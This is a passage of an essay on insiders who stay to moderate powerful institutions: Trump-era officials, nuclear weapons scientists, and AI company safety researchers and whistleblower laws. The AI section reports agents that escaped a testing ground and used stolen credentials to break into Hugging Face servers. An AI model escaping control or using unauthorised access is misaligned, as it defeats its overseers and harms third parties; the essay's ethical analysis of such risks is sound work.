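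Judges deserve some of the credit for restraining Trump in his first term. Kucinskas and Zylan cite New York University research on the administration's regulations, guidance and memos. About three-quarters of those challenged in court had failed or been withdrawn by January 2021.

The change of personnel was also partly Trump's doing. He chose loyalists because he had learned what he wanted and who had stood in his way. If he had been as determined in 2017, he might have replaced the moderates sooner. The difference between the terms therefore reflects a change in Trump as well as in the people around him.

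Particular episodes are better evidence, and they clearly show that some appointees restrained Trump at times. In January 2021, for example, he dropped a plan to use the Justice Department to overturn the election after its leaders threatened to resign. They made that threat openly, however, and the evidence of secret obstruction is much weaker. Kucinskas's interviews suggest that career officials added little restraint.

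The first group may also have made the second term harsher. Rudesill thinks the administration put so much pressure on government professionals partly because some of them had resisted Trump's wrongdoing in his first term. Kucinskas heard James Sherk, a former Trump adviser, argue that federal employees had resisted the president and should be easier to dismiss. OPB's *Under Trump, 317,000 workers are out of the government* (2025) reports that some 317,000 had left by the end of 2025, most by retiring or resigning. Kucinskas saw far less resistance than Sherk alleged. But the anonymous author had announced in a national newspaper that senior officials were thwarting the president, which gave Trump a good reason to demand loyalty. He might have demanded it anyway, but an official considering secret obstruction should count provoking such a demand among the risks.

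### Kinds of government and kinds of order

An official has weak grounds for resisting a lawful but harsh policy if the elected government accepts court rulings and could lose the next election. She can argue against the policy, insist on proper procedure and choose the mildest reading the law allows. If she still can't bear to carry it out, she should leave.

An official should openly refuse an unlawful order, whoever gives it, but governments may dispute what counts as unlawful. Civil Service World's *Civil service expansion has unbalanced the Westminster system* proposes that British officials should have a duty to uphold UK law, while ministers decide how far to risk breaking international law. In February 2025 Trump issued an order that made him and his designees the final authority on legal questions within the executive branch. An official who treats the president's reading as conclusive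 could never find one of his orders illegal. She can better justify her decision if she relies on a source such as a court ruling, the plain words of a statute or the rules of her profession, rather than on her own opinion or the president's.

The argument from elections weakens when a government attacks the institutions that hold it to account, for instance by defying judges, punishing people who report wrongdoing or tampering with the vote. An article in Lawfare argues that the second Trump administration has been closing off all the usual options for officials who object, which are working for change inside government, leaving for a private job and speaking out from an independent institution. In such conditions, an official may be justified in delaying an order until a court can hear the case, or in leaking evidence to the legislature, because judges and voters can then decide. Concealment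 prevents them from deciding, so she should use it only to protect people from serious harm. She also needs evidence of these attacks that her opponents would recognise, such as a court order the government has ignored, because she may otherwise mistake a president she dislikes for a tyrant.

The objection that voters did not choose the official has no force under a dictatorship, because they cannot freely choose or remove the government either. Helmuth James von Moltke would not have wronged an electorate by hiding one of Hitler's orders. An official in such a government still has to ask whether her resistance works and how much she contributes to the regime's crimes by staying.

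An official may, however, block an order that would immediately kill innocent people, under any government and by any means that does less harm. If the government is elected, she should then say publicly that she did it, as Priess asks.

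## Scientists who stayed in nuclear weapons programmes

An official who receives an order to kill innocent people can at least try to block it, but the physicists who designed nuclear weapons had no such chance, because the armed forces had the bombs by the time anyone ordered their use. A physicist who wanted to limit what his government did had to persuade it beforehand or stop working on the weapons. But because very few people understood the subject, he had an advantage over most moderating insiders. The government could not easily replace him and had some reason to listen to him.

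The table compares five choices that scientists in the American and Soviet programmes made between 1944 and 1968.

| Who | What they did | What they hoped for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat | Left the American project in December 1944 | To have no part in a bomb that was no longer needed against Germany | The project went on without him |
| Scientists at the Chicago laboratory | Stayed, and argued in 1945 against bombing Japan without warning | A demonstration, or public surrender terms first | The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
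| Robert Oppenheimer's advisory committee | Opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and mostly stayed after losing | That neither superpower would build it | The United States tested one in 1952 |
| Hans Bethe | Refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, then joined in 1951 | That it would prove impossible, or that the Soviet Union would not get it first | It worked, and he later helped to prepare the 1963 test ban |
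| Andrei Sakharov | Designed Soviet hydrogen bombs and argued against tests | A balance of power with fewer deaths from fallout | The government mostly ignored him, and barred him from secret work in 1968 |

### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined its laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico with a British team in early 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

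Rotblat also began to think that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying that he stayed, very unhappily, because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. This was a reasonable ground for staying, since even a small chance of a German bomb was frightening, but evidence could remove that ground. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

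Germany had been the main motive for many of the others too, and Rotblat wondered why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. These scientists thought the debate about using it should wait until after the test. Others put the debate off until the end of the war with Japan, because the bomb might shorten that war and save American lives. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

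Waiting for the test was a bad plan for anyone with doubts, since a working bomb was what the government needed from them. The plan resembles the effectiveness trap. Saving American lives was a much better reason to stay, but it was a new one. Someone whose original reason for doing a job no longer applies should ask whether she would have taken the job for her new reason. Rotblat is not a neutral witness, since he was explaining why other people had not left as he did. Some of the conversations he reported had also taken place forty years earlier.

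Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to take the laboratory's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but he had to promise not to discuss his reasons for going, and the agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who did not know his reasons could not follow his example. He switched to medical physics and later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Some Manhattan Project colleagues who had stayed joined him at Pugwash, so he could probably have done this work if he had stayed too. Leaving in 1944 mattered mainly because it kept him from helping to finish a weapon he no longer thought justified.

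### The protests of 1945

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote to the government about what to do with the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for building an American one, but it did not propose stopping the work. It asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, and to demonstrate it first to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

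Their main argument, which did not depend on sympathy for the Japanese, was that a surprise attack would destroy the trust governments needed if they were to agree to control nuclear weapons. If no agreement was possible, an early attack would start an arms race sooner, and the United States would do better to delay it and increase its lead. Franck and his colleagues guessed that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb just over four years later.

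James Franck, who chaired the committee, took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that the war secretary, Henry Stimson, was away, so he left the report with an assistant. The physicist Arthur Compton added a note complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. His advisers on the Interim Committee had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

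Compton also belonged to a panel of four scientists, led by Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, which advised the Interim Committee. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 16 June, stated that the panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems. But whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender depended mainly on Japan's leaders, so by their own account the scientists were poorly placed to judge this.

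The panel also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand and inviting their suggestions. An official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, records that the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June with the advice about military use. The committee's only decision about telling the Soviet Union was that President Truman should mention a new kind of weapon at the coming Allied conference in Potsdam. So even the scientists the government trusted most got much less than they asked for when they proposed something new, although the committee accepted their advice when it supported a decision the committee had already made.

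Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the American project, then tried to reach the president directly. He began with a plea not to use the bomb at all. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use it unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues signed it with him.

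Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it passed through two other people before it reached Groves, who did not send it on until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The museum says that Stimson was still in Europe, but his diary entry for 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, places him at the War Department, discussing another paper about the bomb with Groves (reproduced in Ptak, 2008).

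Truman might not have changed his mind even if he had read the petition. The Allies had published surrender terms on 26 July, without mentioning the atomic bomb, and Japan had not accepted them. Truman could have replied that he had already met most of Szilard's conditions.

The Chicago scientists had a good reason to object from inside the project, because nobody outside it knew about the bomb. But they had little to bargain with, since their laboratory had already done most of its work. The scientists the government still needed were at Los Alamos, where the petition did not circulate. The physicist Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures there. Much later, he said Oppenheimer had told him that scientists had no business meddling in politics, and that he was ashamed of having listened. Teller had fallen out with Oppenheimer by then, so he may not be a fair witness, but Oppenheimer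 was certainly advising the government on the use of the bomb at the time of the petition.

After the war, few of the petition's signers continued to work on weapons. Many could not get security clearance, and others no longer wanted to do the work. The government therefore lost most of the insiders who had shown that they would object.

### Oppenheimer's committee and the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen, and adding fuel can make it far more powerful. American scientists had been thinking about one since 1942 but had made little progress. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, several physicists and politicians called for an all-out effort to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, consulted its panel of outside experts, which Oppenheimer chaired.

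All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

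The same report recommended studying ways to make more material for atomic bombs and stepping up work on battlefield atomic weapons. One member, James Conant, hoped that such weapons and larger ground forces would make the hydrogen bomb unnecessary. Like many insiders who stay to moderate policy, the members opposed one policy while helping with others that outside critics might have found nearly as bad.

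Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that some members asked that afternoon whether they should resign. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, urged them not to, and Oppenheimer needed special encouragement to stay.

The public might have listened to a joint resignation. In a poll around the time of the announcement, 73 percent of Americans supported the decision. By March, 68 percent wanted to seek international control before going ahead, although most expected the attempt to fail. However, the members could not have revealed secret facts to support their case, and within days of the announcement, the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union.

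By staying, the committee's members may have slowed the work a little. The director of Los Alamos complained that leading physicists' lack of enthusiasm was making it hard to recruit others, and he wanted Oppenheimer to be more than "neutral". But the main obstacle was that Teller's design did not work, and late in 1950 he had no new ideas for fixing it. Oppenheimer and other advisers then recommended concentrating on atomic bombs. Lewis Strauss, a former commissioner, complained that people who had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds were now using scientific objections instead.

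Those objections did not last. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that seemed workable. Oppenheimer later explained that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. An insider who thinks a policy is wrong but argues that it is impractical has little argument left once someone solves the practical problems.

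In 1952 Oppenheimer served on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first hydrogen bomb test, arguing that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could develop the weapon without testing it. The panel found no support in Washington. Truman did not reappoint Oppenheimer to the advisory committee that summer, and the test took place in the autumn. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance after hearings in which his confidential advice of 1949 was a central issue. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he conceded that the committee's majority had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

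### Bethe and the Soviet rival

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war. In 1949 Teller tried to recruit him to work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe talked at length with another physicist, Victor Weisskopf, and refused because they agreed that even winning a war fought with hydrogen bombs would not leave a world they wanted to preserve. In February 1950 he told Los Alamos that developing the weapon was morally wrong and bad for national security, though he might reconsider if war broke out. He also argued publicly that the United States should promise never to use it first.

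Galison and Bernstein write that after war broke out in Korea that June, Bethe agreed to be a consultant but still hoped the bomb would prove impossible. He joined the project in 1951, after Teller and Ulam's design ended that hope. He had said all along that he would support the work if the Soviet Union might get the bomb first.

Bethe later told an interviewer that he had hoped to be a force for disarmament inside Los Alamos, the usual hope of a moderating insider. He also said that someone else would have done the work if he had refused, but that gave him no reason to join because, unlike George the chemist, he was not keeping out a more dangerous man.

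A rival state is a more serious reason to continue than a zealous colleague, because a country that falls behind may not get a chance to catch up. But American scientists had very little evidence about the Soviet programme. In October 1949 John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that the United States knew almost nothing about Soviet progress and should therefore work as fast as its resources allowed. By this reasoning, a country could justify almost any programme if its rival was secretive.

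The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, twenty months after the United States tested one that an aircraft could carry. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the gap showed that the United States may have missed a chance to prevent the race. He judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisory committee had been basically correct.

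Oppenheimer told a colleague in 1949 that the Soviets would not build the hydrogen bomb if the Americans didn't. He was almost certainly wrong. Sakharov was already working on it, and wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Fermi and Rabi had a better plan because it did not rely on Soviet goodwill. The United States could have watched for a Soviet test and started its own programme if it detected one, with a large stock of atomic bombs to deter an attack in the meantime. But it would have fallen behind for a while, which few politicians would have accepted.

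### Sakharov's objections to testing

Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme in 1948 and became one of its leading designers. He believed that his country had to match the United States to keep the peace, but he came to object to atmospheric tests. In 1958 he published an estimate that radiation from each megaton, the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, would eventually kill about 10,000 people across the world and over many generations. Like the villagers in Glover's example, who each lost one bean to every bandit, the victims could never trace their loss to any one test.

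The Soviet government was happy to publish this while it was campaigning against American tests, but it was much less receptive when Sakharov objected to its own. In 1958 he tried to stop the country from resuming tests, with the help of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the nuclear programme, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. In 1961 he sent Khrushchev a note opposing another resumption, and Khrushchev told him in front of their colleagues to leave politics to the politicians.

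Sakharov went back to work on a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest any country has tested. By his estimate, its explosion that October would eventually kill half a million people. The estimate assumes that even tiny doses of radiation do proportionate harm. That assumption is disputed, but he believed it when he helped build the bomb.

The following year two Soviet laboratories were preparing to test very similar weapons, and Sakharov tried to get one of the tests cancelled as unnecessary. This was the kind of technical question on which a weapons designer should have had the most influence, but the second test went ahead. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he put his head on his desk and wept, and that he learned a person cannot sit on two chairs at once.

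### Detecting tests and the 1963 treaty

Experience in the programmes seems to have mattered most in working out whether a country could test a bomb without being detected. No government would agree to a ban if its rival could cheat, and weapons scientists knew better than almost anyone what an explosion would look like from a distance. In 1958 Bethe led a panel that studied this for President Eisenhower. He then advised the American delegation at a conference in Geneva, where Western and Soviet scientists agreed on the outline of a monitoring network.

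Further research showed that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the conference had assumed. Other American physicists calculated that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. Bethe wanted a ban, but he checked the theory, found it correct and explained it to the Soviet side. This made a complete ban harder to negotiate, though it probably also made him more believable when he said other tests could be detected.

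In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The treaty relied on countries checking on each other from a distance, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested in 1949.

Sakharov may have helped as well. In 1962 he urged the minister responsible for Soviet nuclear weapons to revive the idea of a test ban that exempted underground tests, and the minister passed it on. But the United States and Britain formally proposed such a treaty that same year, and the Cuban missile crisis soon gave both sides a stronger reason to agree. We can't tell how much difference Sakharov made.

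Scientists with technical standing did not always use it to argue for restraint. Teller knew as much about hydrogen bombs as anyone, and he urged senators to reject the test ban treaty. It is unclear whether Bethe needed to work on the hydrogen bomb to be useful later. He already had a great reputation from the war, although he might have lost touch with secret research if he had stayed away. Oppenheimer had at least as much standing, but he had lost his clearance by the time Eisenhower needed advice on a test ban.

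The scientists' work also greatly increased the danger they were trying to limit. The American bomb of March 1954 had a force of 15 megatons, over a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout made Japanese fishermen ill and killed one. The treaty spared people a great deal of fallout, but it did not limit how many weapons a country could build. Both superpowers went on to carry out more tests underground than they had in total before 1963.

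If we ask only what each man changed, Bethe's choice looks defensible. Teller and Ulam had found the crucial design before he joined, so the United States would probably have built the bomb without him, perhaps somewhat later. His work on detection was harder to replace. The case for Sakharov is weaker, because his ideas were central to the early Soviet designs and his objections to particular tests nearly always failed.

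### How they judged their choices

Bethe told the same interviewer that his decision to join had seemed logical, but that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. In 1995 he called on scientists in every country to stop developing nuclear weapons. Conant was harsher about his own service. When his term on the advisory committee ended in 1952, he wrote in his diary that he had spent more than ten years connected with "a bad business now threatening to become really bad".

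The committee's members also regretted their tactics. Rabi thought they should not have gone home straight after the October meeting, which left supporters of the hydrogen bomb free to lobby in Washington. Oppenheimer suggested in 1957 that going along with Conant's outright opposition had been a mistake. Neither man seems to have thought resigning would have worked better.

Sakharov wrote that the nuclear balance may have helped to prevent a third world war, but that he was not at all sure of it. In 1968 the government removed him from secret work after his essay on coexistence and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. He became one of the best-known critics of the Soviet system and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. Part of his authority came from the years he had spent building the bomb, so his later influence does not show that he should have left sooner.

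Rotblat had less to regret than any of them, but he wrote in his essay that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

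## How an AI company differs from a government

Some researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe work for the companies that build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety researchers there test new models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to keep them under human control, and argue for caution. One who thinks her employer is taking unacceptable risks, and stays to reduce them, is a moderating insider, much as Bethe hoped to be at Los Alamos. But she works for a private company, which changes several parts of the argument for staying.

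| How her position differs from an official's | Effect on the case for staying |
|---|---|
| Nobody elected her superiors | Stronger, because she has more right to restrain them |
| Skilled staff are scarce | Weaker for people who build the models, less so for safety staff |
| She chose her employer, knowing its aim | Weaker, because she is more responsible for helping it |
| The main wrong is a risk of disputed size | Mixed, since she may prevent the harm entirely but can't easily tell whether she is helping |
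| Her work may help to sell the product | Usually weaker |
| She has less job security | Weaker, though new laws help a little |

### Restraining executives nobody elected

An official who secretly weakens a policy may be defeating what the voters chose, but a researcher who persuades her AI company to delay a model does not wrong the electorate. If she reports the company to a regulator, she hands the decision to people who answer to an elected government.

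An employee of an AI company still has duties to her employer. She signed a contract and agreed to keep the company's secrets, and its executives are entitled to decide which lawful products to sell. These duties can be outweighed when lives are at stake, but they count against deceiving colleagues or secretly spoiling an experiment. The public did not elect her either, and nobody can correct her judgement if she acts in secret.

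Companies have sometimes asked for too much secrecy. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". One departing OpenAI researcher risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing a permanent non-disparagement agreement, and the company backed down after press coverage. A promise made under that kind of pressure carries little moral weight, especially if it hides a danger to other people.

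### Scarce staff and rival companies

AI companies compete for a small number of leading researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Google lost two prominent ones in a single month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Such departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. A leading researcher might therefore slow her company down by resigning, while few officials could slow a government that way.

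But Shazeer and Jumper both went to competitors. Suppose a resignation would delay a company's next model by two weeks. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a model that powerful arrives two weeks later than it would have. If the rival is only one week behind, it releases such a model first, and the delay is only one week. The resignation could then make things worse if the rival is less careful. If the researcher goes to work for the rival, she may also shorten the delay.

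The effect of her leaving also depends on her work. If she designs training methods, the models may improve more slowly without her, but if she is a safety researcher, the company may just do less safety work and release the model on schedule. The scarcity of her skills is therefore a better reason to leave if she builds the models than if she tests them. A company that needs safety staff to satisfy regulators would lose something if she left, but it could replace her with someone who objects less.

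According to Axios, some AI researchers worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of developing AI. A researcher who waits for a better moment to resign could find that the company no longer needs her.

### Choosing the employer

A career official usually serves whichever government wins the election, but an AI researcher applied for her job knowing what the company was trying to build, and could probably find other well-paid work. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, she bears close to full responsibility for what she contributes, because she acted freely and knowingly. She may also share much of the company's purpose, if she wants advanced AI to exist and objects only to how the company is building it.

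Companies change, however. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and someone who joined it then did not choose the company it later became. Her position is closer to that of an official whose government changed after she joined. Like the physicists who stayed on the Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone, she should ask whether she would take the job today.

Someone who joins an AI company to moderate it can at least decide in advance what would make her leave, before she has colleagues to disappoint or shares to lose. The shares are a serious problem because they tend to rise in value when the company succeeds, which gives her a reason to underestimate the danger. The students in the motorcycle experiment misread a lawsuit in their own favour for much smaller sums. Axios cites a source who says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about recruits coming for the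 money and not the mission.

### A risk of disputed size

When Moltke argued for sparing hostages, the army was already killing people. The main charge against an AI company is that it exposes people to a risk of catastrophe without their consent, and experts disagree widely about how large that risk is.

A researcher can compare staying with leaving even if she doesn't know the size of the risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent without her. Her safety work removes 1 percentage point, a tenth of the risk, but the speed and reputation she lends the company add back half a point, so staying lowers the chance to 9.5 percent. If the chance without her were 0.1 percent, the same proportions would lower it to 0.095 percent. Staying reduces the risk in both cases, so she most needs to know whether she removes more risk than she adds.

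The size of the risk still matters for other reasons. The benefits of the technology might justify a tiny risk, in which case the company may be doing nothing wrong. But it is hard to imagine a benefit that would justify a 10 percent risk, and a researcher who wrongly believes she is reducing a risk that large does far more damage.

She will also find it hard to learn whether she was right. Bernhard Lösener could at least count the people his exemptions covered, but she cannot count any catastrophes she prevented. A year without one might mean that her work succeeded or that there was never much danger.

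Smaller accidents provide some evidence. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing ground. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that such incidents have turned hypothetical risks into documented ones. A researcher can check whether anyone had warned of the fault and whether the company then fixed it, but she can learn little from one break-in about the chance of something thousands of times worse.

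### Safety work that helps the product

Much safety work also makes AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop this method to get AI to do what people want, but it also helped to turn erratic text generators into chatbots that people would pay for. A researcher who improves such a method may prevent some harm while helping to fund a more dangerous model.

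Safety work that sells has an advantage because competitors have a commercial reason to copy it, even if they care little about safety. Safety work with no commercial value depends much more on the goodwill of executives.

Safety staff can also lend the company credibility, as James Thomson did for the White House when he prepared its pamphlet on Vietnam. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, including working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, object that under such a system a company shares only what it wants. They help AI whistleblowers speak out, so they have a stake in the argument. Still, respected safety researchers do make a company's promises easier to believe.

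A researcher can ask whether her findings have ever delayed a release or made the company give something up. If they have only provided reassuring passages for launch documents, she is probably helping the company more than restraining it.

### Job security and whistleblower laws

Career civil servants usually have tenure, swear an oath or follow a public code, and can use published procedures for dissent, though the Trump administration has shown how quickly such protection can weaken. Most AI company staff have much less protection. In California, employers can by default dismiss people with or without cause (ALFA International, *California*, 2024). An AI researcher therefore has less freedom to object than a civil servant, unless her managers want her to.

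In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of violating its policies on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns. Korbak had been a contact for METR, a nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI has not given enough detail for outsiders to judge the dispute, but other staff now have a reason to hesitate before speaking to an evaluator.

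California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026 and gives some employees new whistleblower protection. From 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act extends the Whistleblowing Directive to reports about AI. The table draws on the text of SB 53 on the legal website FindLaw and on a guide to the directive by Koivula and Koch.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Whistleblowing Directive |
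|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees when they report breaches of the law | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, if EU law governs the relationship |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A suspected breach of the AI Act |
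| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority |
| Telling the public | No explicit protection | Protection if earlier reports brought no adequate response, or if danger is imminent |
| Who must prove what | If the employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove it would have acted anyway | The employer must show that the punishment was unrelated to the report |

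SB 53 lets safety staff report a danger even if the company has broken no law, but the danger must involve a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

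The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* welcomes this channel but finds weaknesses in the law. The law does not cover contractors, who often do safety testing. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although an employee can also sue for damages. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if the company has broken no law, so the law may protect a researcher whose warning leads to no action. It does not list independent evaluators among the people she can tell, so it probably would not protect her just for talking to one.

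It is also unclear how many companies the law covers. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI, but METR (2026) also treats Anthropic and Google as covered.

European regulators have more power to act on a report. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office has been able since August to demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People outside Europe can use its anonymous reporting tool, but AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) warns that someone employed in California gets no European protection from retaliation. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the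 rules protect even someone in Europe who reports a risk from a model their company uses only internally. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reports that none of the 27 member states had fully complied with the directive by April.

Starting in January 2027, an Illinois law will protect AI safety staff, and METR thinks it may cover disclosures to the press. A bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, without setting a threshold of 50 victims. The bill was still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to pass a stronger version.

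These laws somewhat strengthen the case for staying, since an employee can see evidence that outsiders can't and can now report some of it with less fear. But she may be able to report only once, because even if the company keeps her on, it could find reasons to exclude her from sensitive work. Knowing this, she might wait for overwhelming evidence and report the danger too late.

### Who controls the company

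A researcher who loses an argument with her manager needs to know who could overrule him. In a company, that is usually the board and whoever elects it, whereas in a democratic government it is eventually the legislature or the voters.

Anthropic is unusual in letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elect most of its board.

An insider who stays to moderate the company, but has failed to persuade its executives, could therefore hope that directors whom the investors did not choose would listen. Before relying on them, she would want to know whether the trust or its directors have ever opposed the executives on something that mattered to the executives, and who could change the trust's powers.

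### What companies and governments have in common

A safety researcher still works in a hierarchy. She may write the assessment of a new model, but executives decide whether to release it. They can thank her warmly for her candour and then reject her advice, as Lyndon Johnson did with George Ball over Vietnam. She should judge her influence by what they do after she objects.

Secrecy limits her much as it limited the nuclear scientists. Her best evidence is often confidential, so if she resigns in protest, the public may hear only that she was worried. Colleagues in other teams may not know about the problem either. If she hides her doubts to keep her influence, her presence may reassure them that the risks are acceptable.

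Standards can slip gradually in a company too. Each model is usually only somewhat more capable than the last, and a researcher who compares it with its predecessor may approve something she would have refused to work on when she joined. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any major change to it. An employee can report a company that breaks these rules. But a company that openly weakens its framework and publishes its reasons may be within the law, so the researcher needs her own record of what she once thought unacceptable.

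## Safety researchers' reasons for staying, put to the same tests

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they had to win the race because no rival would act as responsibly. According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026), he left after four months, two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

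Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly confirmed parts of his account and stayed. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, speaking only for himself, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

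The three agreed about much of the danger but made different choices. This may partly reflect their jobs, since Coxon helped make models more powerful and the other two work on controlling them. Hubinger is an imperfect example of a moderating insider, since he believes Anthropic "is trying its best" and seems to object to the race more than to his employer.

### A less careful rival would lead

Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The second reason is the replacement argument applied to a company. Its strongest form is that somebody will build superintelligence soon, and that the world will be safer if the leading company is one that would spend time and money on safety.

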